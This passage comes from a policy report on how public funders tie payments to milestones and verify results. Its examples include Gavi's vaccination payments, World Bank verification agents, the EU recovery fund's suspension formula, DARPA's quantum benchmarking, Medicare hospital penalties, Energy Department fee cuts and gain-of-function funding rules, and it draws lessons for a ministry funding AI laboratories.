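A small first tranche makes it easier for the funder to stop. In the example, the funder carries on because it has only $10 million left to pay for something worth $12 million. If a first tranche of $5 million paid for enough work to show that the project was poor, finishing would cost another $15 million and the funder would do better to stop. The same is true of any first tranche below $8 million that pays for enough work to reveal the problem.

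Dewatripont and Maskin's own solution is to divide the money between two funders. Suppose that a poor project, once finished, is worth either $20 million or nothing. It has a 75% chance of being worth $20 million if the first funder supervises it closely, which costs $3 million, and a 45% chance if not. A single funder would supervise, because doing so raises the project's average value by $6 million, more than the cost.

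Now suppose a second funder has to provide the second $10 million and cannot see how closely the first one supervised. Even if it expects close supervision, it needs about $13.3 million from a success to break even. That leaves $6.7 million for the first funder, which then gains only $2 million on average from supervising closely, less than the supervision costs. Without supervision the project is worth $9 million on average, so the second funder refuses to put in $10 million, and poor teams, foreseeing this, do not apply.

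Copying this arrangement inside a government is difficult. A second official with the same budget and information would also find that finishing the project gains $2 million. It helps that this official would have no earlier decision to defend, but the ministry would also need to limit the official's decision to whether the laboratory met the milestone. Senior politicians can still overrule both officials. In Intel's case, the Commerce lawyer told the company that the president expected to announce the deal that Friday.

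A funder has more reason to stop paying when a rival recipient could make better use of the money. If another team has a good project ready, the same $10 million would gain $5 million there, compared with $2 million from finishing the poor one. This works only if the budget is fixed, since a ministry that can ask for more money may fund both. There must also be a rival that can do the work. Intel's chief executive described it as the only company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced logic chips in the United States, which would have made it hard for Commerce to take the money elsewhere. A ministry would be in a similar position if only one laboratory could carry out its AI project.

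Leniency costs a funder more when its criteria are published, because future applicants can see when it has been lenient. If letting one poor project continue gains $2 million, and attracting another poor project later costs $8 million, leniency loses money on average when it has more than a one-in-four chance of attracting another. Applicants can learn that a funder is strict only if it publishes its milestones in advance and discloses every waiver and the reason for it. US defence procurement goes further. If a weapons programme's costs grow too much, there is a legal presumption that it will end unless officials certify that it should continue.

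NASA had several of these advantages when it dropped Rocketplane Kistler. It had paid out little of the award, the missed target was clear, and other firms wanted the work.

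## Who decides that a milestone has been met

NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler without much argument because it is easy to check whether a company has raised $500 million. Public money often pays for results that are harder to check, such as higher vaccination rates or better tax laws, and a verifier has to decide whether the evidence justifies payment. The verifier may accept a project that has not met the condition (a *false pass*), so the funder pays for a result it did not get, or reject a project that has met it (a *false fail*), so the recipient goes unpaid for work it did.

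Funders have tried several kinds of verifier. Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, relied heavily on reports from the governments it was paying. The World Bank uses outside agents to check such reports. The European Commission judges the evidence itself. The US defence research agency has assembled a large team of government scientists to test companies' claims.

### Taking the recipient's word

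In the 2000s Gavi paid governments a fixed sum for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments counted the children, mostly from clinic records.

Suppose a fund pays $15 for each additional child vaccinated, and a country reports vaccinating 400,000 infants last year and 500,000 this year. The fund pays $1.5 million for 100,000 additional children. But the clinics vaccinated 380,000 and then 440,000, so the true rise was 60,000 and the fund paid $25 for each additional child. The clinics overcounted in both years. If the error had stayed at 20,000, it would have cancelled out when the fund subtracted last year's total from this year's. Because it grew to 60,000, the fund paid $600,000 too much. Paying for reported growth gives everyone who fills in a form a reason to let the error grow.

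Something similar happened to Gavi. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask parents about their children's vaccinations, and found that vaccination had risen much less than governments had reported. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) found that official statistics in several African countries exaggerated progress for two reasons. Governments misled donors, as in the vaccination scheme, and frontline staff misled their own governments. For example, schools that had begun to receive a grant for each pupil reported enrolments that surveys did not confirm. A ministry can therefore send a false report in good faith, and an auditor who only compares its totals with the clinics' registers will not notice.

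Surveys would have caught much of this, and Gavi later brought them into its payments, but they are better at showing that a country's reports are badly wrong than at setting the exact sum it should receive each year. If the fund in the example surveyed 2,000 randomly chosen infants each year, its estimate of the 60,000 rise could easily be out by 17,000 in either direction, or more than a quarter of the payment, even if every parent remembered correctly.

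### Sending someone to check

The World Bank's Program-for-Results loans support a government's own programme and release money when the programme achieves agreed results, which the Bank calls *disbursement-linked indicators*. The Bank and the borrower agree in advance how much each result is worth and how to verify it. An *independent verification agent*, which may be a national audit office, a university or a private firm, checks the results and reports what it finds. The Bank then decides how much to release.

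Suppose a loan sets aside $10 million to bring reliable electricity to 500 rural clinics, and the health ministry reports that it has finished. The agent visits 50 clinics chosen at random and finds that 45 have power. If the agreement pays $20,000 per clinic, the Bank can apply the 90% success rate to all 500 and release $9 million. If the agreement pays only if all 500 have power, the ministry gets nothing for the about 450 it has finished, and everyone involved has a strong reason to overlook a few clinics without power.

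The agent is also more likely to find failures if it visits more clinics. If one clinic in ten has no power, an agent that visits 20 has about a 12% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 50 visits, that chance falls below 1%. But more visits cost more and delay the ministry's payment.

An agent that is independent of the clinics may still depend on the ministry. If the ministry hires the agent and also awards the next contract, the agent may lose that contract by writing a harsh report. A funder that wants failures reported honestly should appoint the agent directly, or at least fix the agent's fee and term before the first inspection.

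### Putting a price on a missed reform

Judging a pension reform is harder than counting clinics. The European Commission has had to judge such reforms through the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's main fund for recovery from the Covid-19 pandemic, which stood at €577 billion at the end of January 2026. Each member state drew up a plan of reforms and investments, with milestones, such as a new law, and numerical targets, such as 10,000 renovated homes. Apart from advances, all payments depend on meeting these milestones and targets rather than on what the work cost (European Court of Auditors, 2026).

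To claim an instalment, a state sends the Commission its evidence, a management declaration and a summary of its audits. The Commission has two months to give a preliminary assessment. Before deciding what to pay, it hears the opinion of the Economic and Financial Committee, a group of senior finance officials from the member states, which are themselves recipients. According to EU Monitor, the Commission has published its preliminary assessments so that states can see whether it treats them equally.

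The state must achieve "satisfactory fulfilment", a legal test that leaves some room for judgement. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its methodology for assessing satisfactory implementation* reports that the Commission tolerates minimal deviations, including up to 5% of the amount allocated to a measure and small departures from the planned timing, procedure or even substance. Without some tolerance, a state that renovated 9,990 homes instead of 10,000 would fail, and the Commission would spend its two months on trivial disputes.

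For larger shortfalls, EU law allowed the Commission to suspend all or part of a payment, but the Commission at first had no published method for calculating how much to suspend. The European Court of Auditors and the European Parliament pressed it to produce one, according to EIPA, a training institute for European officials. The Commission published the formula in February 2023, in an annex to its *Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2023).

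The Commission first divides the value of a state's plan by its number of milestones and targets to get a *unit value*. In its example, a €40 billion plan with 175 milestones and targets has a unit value of €229 million. The Commission then multiplies the unit value by a coefficient that depends on what the state has missed.

| What the state missed | Coefficient | Amount suspended in the €40 billion plan |
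|---|---|---|
| The entry into force of a reform, or its final step | 5 | €1,143 million |
| A milestone or target of a large investment that has no more than five | 2 | €457 million |
| Most other investment milestones and targets | 1 | €229 million |
| An intermediate step, or any part of a very small investment | 0.5 | €114 million |

Finally, the Commission can raise the resulting amount for a measure that was especially important to the plan's approval, and lower it if the state has done part of the work.

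Suppose this state asks for an instalment of €3 billion. It has met most of its milestones, but parliament has not passed a promised pension law and builders have renovated 8,000 homes instead of 10,000. The Commission suspends €1,143 million for the missing law. The renovations are 20% short of their target, so it also suspends 20% of the €229 million tied to that target, or €46 million. It pays the other €1.81 billion at once, and the state has six months to pass the law and renovate the remaining 2,000 homes to collect the rest.

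Lithuania was the first country to receive a partial payment of this kind. According to EIPA, the Commission found in 2023 that Lithuania had met 31 of 33 milestones and had fallen short on two about taxation. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the Commission would have had to withhold the whole payment or pay in full despite the two unmet milestones.

The formula is quick and predictable, but the amounts it suspends have little to do with what a measure costs. In the €40 billion plan, an investment counts as very small if it is worth €40 million or less. Missing one of its milestones suspends €114 million, almost three times the budget of even the largest such investment. A €5 billion investment with two milestones would lose €914 million if the state missed both, less than a fifth of its budget, unless the Commission raised the figure. The unit value also falls as a state divides its plan into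 more milestones, and would halve if the plan had 350 instead of 175. States wrote their original plans before the formula existed, so few can have exploited this. A ministry that published such a formula before negotiating with AI laboratories should expect them to ask for many small milestones, and would do better to agree a price for each milestone.

If a state misses a milestone on the audit and control system that protects the EU's money, the Commission must suspend the whole instalment, not just part of it, and every later one. This is harsh but makes sense, because the Commission relies on the state's own controls when it judges the evidence for all the other milestones.

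### Results that recipients undo

A country could pass a pension law to collect an instalment, then repeal the law the following year. EU law therefore makes each payment conditional on the country not having reversed what it did to meet earlier milestones. The European Commission's *Reversal of Milestones and Targets under the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2023) explains how the Commission applies this rule.

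If a state reverses a measure, the Commission uses the same formula to calculate the milestone's value and deducts that amount from a later payment. It aims to leave the EU budget where it would have been if the state had never met the milestone. In the example, repealing the pension law would cost the state €1,143 million.

The threat works only while there is a later payment to cut. In its *Guidelines for Member States on operational aspects related to the final phase* (2026), the European Commission undertakes to deal with every reversal by the time of the final payment. From 2027, it will follow up many of the reforms through its yearly review of national economic policies, where it can criticise a repeal but will have no recovery fund instalment left to reduce. A holdback would have kept some leverage. The same problem would arise if our hospital laboratory switched off a costly safety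 control after receiving its last tranche.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors has criticised the fund for telling the public too little about who received the money, what the measures actually cost and what they achieved. In its press release of May 6, 2026, *EU's multi-billion COVID fund not transparent enough*, the Court asks the EU to close these gaps in future budgets. According to Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *Recovery*, the Commission replied that the fund was effective and had robust safeguards for transparency.

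If the state in the example renovates its 10,000 homes for half the expected price, it has delivered what it promised, and the Commission need not examine thousands of builders' invoices. But without the actual costs, nobody can tell whether the homes were good value or whether to pay less for the next target. Fraud checks are also still needed when payments depend on results, since a state can reach its target by paying dishonest contractors. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors raise fraud concerns over EU's €650m Covid recovery fund* describes another report from the auditors in 2026, which found weaknesses in how the fund detects, reports and corrects fraud.

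A more basic criticism is that a state can meet a milestone without achieving the reform's purpose. Poland Insight's *EU recovery funds still falling short in supporting European businesses* reports that the auditors examined reforms meant to make life easier for businesses and found that only a small share of the completed ones had delivered tangible results. The Commission may still have judged every one of those milestones correctly. A state meets a milestone for a new law when the law takes effect, but businesses may notice a difference years later or not at all. More careful verification would not have helped, because the milestones themselves were poorly chosen.

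The scheme was also slower than planned. By the end of 2023 the Commission had paid out about €213 billion, including €56.5 billion in advances, according to the European Court of Auditors (2024). States had requested €228 billion by then, compared with the €273 billion the Commission had expected. Seven states had not yet received any money for meeting milestones.

### A deadline for the verifier

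The fund is now closing, and both the states and the Commission have deadlines. States had to finish all their work by August 31, 2026, and submit their last claims by September 30. The Commission planned to send its preliminary assessments to the Economic and Financial Committee by November 20, receive the committee's opinion by December 8 and authorise payments by December 18. It must make the payments by December 31.

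The Commission had 51 days, until a deadline in November, to judge claims that arrived on the last permitted date. It warned states beforehand that it did not intend to wait for missing or corrected documents if doing so would risk missing the deadline. This made it more likely that the Commission would judge a target unmet when the state had met it. For example, a state might have renovated every home in its target but lack usable records of the work. The risk was greatest for targets that the Commission checks by sampling, which often take several rounds of questions. The Commission encouraged states to reduce this risk by sharing evidence informally before they submitted a claim.

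Before August 31, a state with a suspended payment could still make up the shortfall and collect the money. After that date no new work counted, so the Commission moved straight to a permanent reduction, calculated with the same formula. A state has two months to object, and the Commission pays the undisputed part in the meantime. States that had reversed an earlier reform could still restore it after August 31, until the Commission authorised the payment.

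Some states may also have to return part of their advances. The Commission deducts advances gradually from later payments, so if a state earns too few of those payments, the Commission can recover whatever is still owed at the end of the year.

The final sums will not be known until the Commission has made its last payments and settled any objections, some of which may run into 2027. Even a high pass rate could partly reflect changes to the milestones. The Commission advised every state to revise its plan by the end of 2025 and remove obstacles to finishing on time, and all of them did so or began to. Some revisions will have replaced work that had become impossible or pointless, but a state can also pass more milestones by promising less.

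The EU may soon use this method far more. Under the proposed budget for 2028 to 2034, most EU payments to member states would depend on meeting milestones and targets, not on costs incurred, according to an opinion from the European Court of Auditors (2026). The auditors describe the new model as largely inspired by the recovery fund.

### Testing claims that few outsiders can judge

Commission officials can read a law and count homes, but very few people can tell whether a company's design for a quantum computer will work. Quantum computers would use the physics of very small particles to solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot, and companies have been promising useful ones for years. In 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build a useful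 one by 2033, meaning one whose computing is worth more than it costs.

The programme has three stages, and the amounts at stake rise steeply. DARPA lists the companies taking part as of October 8, 2026.

| Stage | What the company has to show | Expected length | Maximum award | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible design | 6 months | $1 million | 2 |
| B | A sound research plan, with its risks | About 12 months | $15 million | 7 |
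| C | That the machine can be built and will work | About 36 months | $300 million | 6 |

DARPA separates payment from judgments of quality in the first $1 million it offers new entrants. Its call for proposals, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), offers up to $150,000 for an opening meeting, $500,000 for a review of the draft design in the fourth month and $350,000 for the final report. Each payment depends on delivering a report, while the quality of the design affects whether the government invites the company to negotiate for the next stage.

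That invitation is a *go/no-go decision*, a scheduled choice to continue or end a project. Unlike the EU's formula, it allows no partial result. But a company with a disappointing design still gets paid for explaining it properly, so an honest expert on the government's team can say no without leaving the company with unpaid bills. The company still has a strong incentive to make its design look good, because it could go on to receive up to $315 million. To guard against this, the agency depends on the quality of the people who read the report.

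Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans 'major expansion' of quantum computing push next month* (2025) describes that team as about 200 experts from government laboratories and publicly funded research centres. They kept their own jobs but spent 60 to 70 per cent of their time on the agency's quantum work, equivalent to about 130 full-time staff. None had a financial stake in the outcome. Joe Altepeter, who then ran the programme, said the team's size and cost roughly doubled at each stage, so the agency spends most on checking the companies that have passed the cheaper tests. He expected the whole programme to cost more than $1 billion.

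In its answers to applicants' questions, DARPA also warns that an organisation paid to help with testing may be barred from competing, and may have to declare its role when it bids for other government quantum work. These limits on verifiers matter because the field is small, and the people best able to judge a design often work for a rival.

Altepeter warned that the wrong measure can favour the wrong people. If a space agency ranked rocket makers by the greatest height they had reached, someone on a ladder would beat an engineer testing a motor on the ground. A count of *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer, could mislead in the same way. In October 2023 Atom Computing, then in a pilot version of the programme, announced a machine with 1,180 qubits, among the most anyone had built, according to PostQuantum's *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven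 Contenders*. The agency soon dropped Atom Computing but advanced Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had shown less in public.

Atom Computing was allowed to reapply and joined the first stage of the full programme. It reached the second stage in November 2025 and entered the third in October 2026, along with Diraq, IBM and IonQ. The earlier rejection may have been a false fail, or the design may have improved since. PostQuantum suggests instead that the pilot was looking for neglected approaches, and several other groups were already working on Atom Computing's. Letting rejected companies reapply limits the damage from a mistake, but a laboratory that loses its only grant may have to dismiss its staff before it can do so.

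PsiQuantum's progress shows how long such testing can take. The company entered the pilot in January 2023 and reached the final stage in February 2025. It signed a $31.8 million agreement that September and another for $125 million in July 2026. The company says it hosted dozens of experts during 2025, who reviewed its designs, watched demonstrations and tested components (PsiQuantum, 2026). Three and a half years after PsiQuantum entered the pilot, the agency has not given a final verdict on whether the company's machine will work.

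To avoid penalizing companies for the wait, the agency plans to negotiate the next stage before the current one ends, so that work need not stop, and it lets companies in the first stage finish early. It also keeps the companies' own money at risk by capping its payments in the final stage at half of what a company spends each year on developing the computer. A company that spends $120 million a year could receive at most $60 million a year, and would need five years to collect the full $300 million.

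The agency can afford only a limited number of good results. It judges each company against published criteria rather than against the others. This avoids disputes about rankings, like the one over scores in South Korea's public AI programme, but it also means any number of companies can pass. With six companies in the final stage, the maximum awards already add up to $1.8 billion. Altepeter said in 2025 that he might not have enough money for every company that qualified, and that "we're definitely trying to eliminate companies". A verifier who knows the budget is short has a reason to be stricter, even if the criteria have not changed.

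### Keeping the evidence secret

Companies show the agency their best evidence because it promises to keep that evidence confidential. Under the 2026 terms, the testing team may not show a company's confidential design data to anyone outside the programme without written permission. The team therefore sees far more evidence than any outside scientist, but outsiders cannot check the team's reasoning.

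Microsoft has used the agency's assessment to defend its results against public criticism. In June 2026 the physicist Henry Legg argued in *Nature* that the company had failed to demonstrate the new type of qubit on which its computer depends. Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up* reports that Microsoft published a rebuttal and stood by its results. In a statement, the company also pointed out that the agency had moved it into the final stage after examining both its public and unpublished results.

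PostQuantum, a consultant's blog, calls this a mistake about what the final stage means. The agency has admitted Microsoft to that stage but has not yet said that the company passed it. This seems right. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* that Micah Stoutimore, the programme's managing director, described the final stage in October as "moving from plans to proof". But the agency's decision is still some evidence in Microsoft's favour, because the agency's experts have seen data that Legg has not and could have ended the project. An outsider cannot tell how strong that evidence is without knowing which tests the company passed.

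An AI laboratory would probably insist on secrecy before it let a ministry's experts examine an unreleased model. The ministry could agree to keep the data confidential while reserving the right to publish the question its experts asked, the test they used and their answer. It would need to include this right in the grant agreement before the first test, because a laboratory that has just failed a test has little reason to consent to publication.

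## Funding tied to safety in hospitals, nuclear laboratories and virus research

The US government ties public money to safety in several fields, although safety is mostly the absence of accidents, which is harder to measure than the number of homes renovated. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays less to hospitals where more patients come to harm. After a serious failure at one of its nuclear laboratories, the Energy Department cuts the profits of the company that runs the laboratory. Agencies that fund biology must refuse to pay for experiments that could make a pathogen too dangerous.

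### How Medicare scores a hospital

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) penalises the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on infections and other harm patients suffer during treatment. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program* works through the calculation for an invented Hospital A.

The score has six parts. Five are infection ratios, which divide the number of infections a hospital had by the number that government statisticians predicted for it, given its circumstances. The sixth is a weighted average of ten other measures of patient safety. CMS trims extreme results so that no single one dominates, then calculates how many standard deviations each result lies above or below the national average. The score is the mean of these six values, and higher scores are worse.

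| Measure | Hospital A | National average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety composite | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.118 | −0.34 |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 0.922 | 1.048 | 0.164 | −0.77 |
| Urinary infections from catheters | 0.112 | 0.998 | 0.480 | −1.85 |
| Infections after colon surgery or hysterectomy | 2.353 (trimmed from 2.795) | 0.965 | 0.713 | +1.95 |
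| MRSA bloodstream infections | 1.366 | 1.001 | 0.514 | +0.71 |
| *C. difficile* infections | 0.919 | 0.979 | 0.348 | −0.17 |
| **Mean** | | | | **−0.08** |

The cut-off for the worst quarter in this example is 0.33, so Hospital A keeps its full payment. It is among the worst 5% of hospitals for surgical infections, but its very low rate of catheter infections offsets this. If nothing else changed, its catheter infections would have to rise from 11% of the predicted number to about 129% before it lost any money.

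A hospital scoring above the cut-off loses 1% of its CMS payments under traditional Medicare for the whole year. A hospital with $200 million in such payments would lose $2 million with a score of either 0.34 or 2, but nothing with a score of 0.32. A modest improvement by a hospital far above the cut-off therefore would not reduce its penalty.

CMS ranks hospitals against each other, so it doesn't have to decide how many infections are acceptable. But about a quarter of hospitals will lose funding even if every hospital halves its infections. A ministry that ranked four AI laboratories this way would penalize one every year, no matter how safe they all became.

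### Whether the penalties made hospitals safer

The penalties began in October 2014. Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, note that early evaluations reported a fall in hospital-acquired conditions, but later studies found no clear link between being penalised and the quality of care. A national fall is weak evidence that the penalties worked, since hospitals had other reasons to fight infections.

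A better test compares hospitals just above the cut-off with those just below it, which are nearly identical except that one group lost money. In 2019 a team led by Roshun Sankaran made that comparison and found no significant improvement in hospital-acquired conditions, readmissions or deaths after a penalty. Receiving a penalty therefore did little, but the comparison cannot measure the effect of the threat of a penalty, because hospitals on both sides of the cut-off faced it.

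*Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) comes closer to testing the threat of penalties. It compared infections after the two kinds of surgery that counted towards the score with infections after other operations, before and after the programme began. If the threat worked, infections should have fallen faster after the surgeries that counted, but Gai found no significant difference. The data end in September 2015, only a year after the first penalties, so hospitals may have needed longer to change how they worked.

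Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues suggest that frequent changes to the scoring may partly explain why penalties do not match quality of care. If a new formula can move a hospital in or out of the worst quarter, its managers have less reason to treat the penalty as a measure of their infection control.

Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024) studied 3,117 hospitals in *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*. They found that major teaching hospitals that also served many poor patients were twice as likely to be penalised as hospitals that did neither. These hospitals may be less safe, or their patients may be sicker in ways that the predictions miss. If the predictions are missing how sick patients are, Medicare is taking money from the hospitals that accept the hardest patients. CMS has kept the programme for fiscal year 2027, according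 to the Virginia Department of Health (2026).

### The argument over readmissions

A separate Medicare programme penalises hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often within 30 days of going home. For each of several conditions, CMS compares a hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients like its own. The larger the excess, the more CMS cuts the hospital's payments, up to a legal limit. This avoids the sharp cut-off in the infection programme.

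*Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals under Medicare’s Hospital Readmissions* reports that readmissions fell for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and that hospitals serving many poor patients improved at least as much as the rest. Medicare still penalised a larger share of those hospitals in every year from 2013 to 2016, because the penalty depends on a hospital's readmission rate rather than how much it has improved.

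Some of the fall came from a change in paperwork. Around the time Congress created the programme, Medicare began to accept more diagnoses on each claim. The same patients then looked sicker, so more of their readmissions counted as expected, even without any cheating by hospitals. Christopher Ody and colleagues concluded in 2019 that researchers had therefore credited the programme with too much of the decline.

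A more serious charge is that the programme caused deaths. A hospital can lower its readmissions by caring for patients better after they leave, or by turning away people who need to come back. In 2018 Rishi Wadhera and colleagues found that after the programme began, more patients with heart failure or pneumonia died within 30 days of discharge. Heart attack patients showed no such increase. When the team counted deaths from the date of admission instead, the association was no longer significant. But earlier that year, Rohan Khera and colleagues had reported that deaths after discharge were already rising for heart failure and pneumonia before the programme, and did not rise faster once the penalties began.

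Khera's point weakens the case that the penalties caused deaths, but it does not settle the question because no comparable group of American hospitals was exempt from the programme. CMS could have made the dispute less likely by giving deaths at least as much weight as readmissions, so that a hospital would not benefit when a patient died instead of being readmitted.

### Cutting the profit of a nuclear laboratory

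The US government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories but hires contractors to run them. It reimburses their costs and pays them a fee, which is their profit. Each year officials decide how much of the fee the contractor has earned through its work. They can then reduce that amount for safety or security failures under a standard contract clause, *970.5215-3 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024).

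| Degree of failure | Share of earned fee lost | Safety example | Secrecy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% to 100% | A failure that kills or seriously injures a worker, or could be expected to | Not promptly reporting a leak of Top Secret nuclear data |
| Second | 11% to 26% | Not following the approved safety management system | Not promptly reporting a leak of Secret nuclear data |
| Third | Up to 11% | Not telling the department about an event that the contract requires the company to report | Not promptly reporting a suspected breach of the secrecy rules |

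The ranges were almost the same in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). If a contractor has earned $40 million and a worker dies because of a safety violation, the official in charge must take at least $10.4 million and may take all of it. To choose the amount, the official weighs how much control the contractor had over the event, what the contractor did to prevent it, and whether the contractor found and dealt with the problem itself.

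The department can act even if it learns of the failure years later. If it has already paid the fee, the contractor must return the excess at once. This is stronger than most clawbacks because the department can usually deduct the money from a later fee instead of suing for it.

The best-known cut of this kind followed an accident in February 2014. A drum of waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radioactive material. Workers at the laboratory had packed the waste with an organic absorbent that reacted with it. The Energy Department later withheld most of the fee that the laboratory's contractor could have earned that year.

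The fee cut cost the company's owners money without closing the laboratory, because the government kept reimbursing salaries and safety work. Medicare's 1% penalty, by contrast, comes out of the same hospital budget that pays for nurses and infection control. A ministry could copy the Energy Department by splitting an AI grant into running costs and a fee, and cutting only the fee after safety failures. This would be easy with a company, but a university department has no shareholders, so the fee would have to be something its staff value, such as unrestricted money for future research.

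The contractor can never lose more than its fee, but the accident shut the repository for years, and the recovery cost far more than a year's profit at Los Alamos. A company that compared only its own gains and losses would still spend too little on preventing the worst accidents.

### Deciding which virus research is too dangerous

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new abilities, and a small part of it could make a virus or bacterium spread more easily or kill more people. Scientists do this work to learn which natural strains are dangerous and how to treat them. Cutting a fee afterwards would be little use if the research caused a pandemic, so the US government has tried to judge the risk before it pays. It has spent more than a decade trying to define the research it wants to stop.

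In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause also covered some work that few people thought dangerous, including efforts to adapt MERS to mice so that scientists could test treatments, and officials soon exempted several projects. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review framework, under which a panel at the health department examined the riskiest proposals.

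The magazine Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, which might mean the proposals were safe. The panel saw only what the funding agencies sent it, and those agencies had chosen the projects, so even a strict panel could not have acted on a dangerous experiment that they did not refer.

Rules issued in 2024 would have brought more studies under special review, though they were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Funding agencies would still have decided which experiments qualified. The rules never took effect. The day before their May 6, 2025 start date, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days,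 according to the Congressional Research Service.

The order also suspended work in the meantime. In June 2025 the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

Staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged safe. NIH leadership overruled them and ordered a pause on the full list. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because they had been asked only to identify projects. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, objects that the decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's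 own reviewers considered safe. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether "potentially dangerous" covers every project that matches the words of the order, or only those that still worry an expert who has read the proposal.

The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions:

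- It aims to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce one, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one.
- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

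Earlier rules relied on lists of named pathogens, which are easy to check but omit any organism that nobody has thought to add. The new policy covers every biological agent and bases decisions on what could go wrong, so it includes unlisted organisms, but its decisions are much harder to predict. Suppose a team exposes tuberculosis bacteria to an antibiotic to learn which mutations let them survive. Doctors need to know this, but the experiment also produces bacteria that resist a useful drug, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government may fund the experiment then depends on how bad an escape would be. Reviewers should also weigh the benefits for new treatments, but the policy gives no scale for doing so.

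The probabilities are just as vague. A "substantial risk" leads to a ban, and a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by people with relevant expertise, leads to a review. Neither term is defined by a number, so two universities could put the same 5% chance in different categories. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall also points out that scientists often run an experiment because they can't predict the result.

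Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told *Science* that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but says that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

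### Who reviews the research now

Scientists must now state in writing whether a proposal could fall under the policy, and their institution must certify the application. If the answer is yes, the institution and the scientist write a risk assessment and a plan for keeping the work within the rules. The independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly account of its recommendations. It also receives the scientists' statements, and each year it may audit up to a quarter of those that answered no. On paper, this reduces the main flaw of the 2017 framework, because the reviewers can check some projects that nobody has referred to them.

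A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, which gives universities a strong reason to monitor their staff.

The policy called for the review body to be set up by October 2026 and for the funding agencies to issue guidance by November. Research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report, says that 40 projects were still paused in September, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some projects that studied antibodies against deadly viruses without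 using any pathogens had also stopped. By September, the earliest suspensions had lasted more than a year.

Funding conditions also leave much of the risk unaddressed. An institution that takes federal money must report its privately funded work of this kind, but one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research would need a new law. The policy also exempts purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity on the government's list takes part.

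### Judging safety before or after the harm

Counting outcomes works best for harms that are common and limited. Thousands of hospital patients get infections, so Medicare can compare hospitals without inspecting each ward, although chance still has a large effect on the figures.

When disasters are rare, a yearly count of them is almost always zero. Suppose a careful laboratory has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of releasing a dangerous virus, and a careless one has a one-in-100 chance. A funder that paid on outcomes would pay both in full in about 99 years out of 100. The Energy Department's clause partly avoids this problem because a contractor can lose money not only for injuries but also for warning signs, such as ignoring its safety system or leaving known faults unrepaired. But officials must then inspect the laboratory and use judgement, which is more expensive than counting and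 easier to dispute.

Prior review is the only one of these methods that can stop a single catastrophic experiment, but its mistakes are the hardest to see. A project that reviewers wrongly approve will probably cause no harm, because even careless laboratories rarely have a disaster. If they wrongly reject a project, any treatment it would have led to never appears, and nobody can identify the patients it would have helped. Reviewers also take the blame for accidents but seldom for missed discoveries, which makes them more cautious.

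A ministry funding the hospital AI system could use each of these methods for a different hazard. It could count missed urgent patients once hospitals use the system, and cut the laboratory's fee if patient records leak through carelessness. A review would make sense before the laboratory published the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

### When honesty costs money

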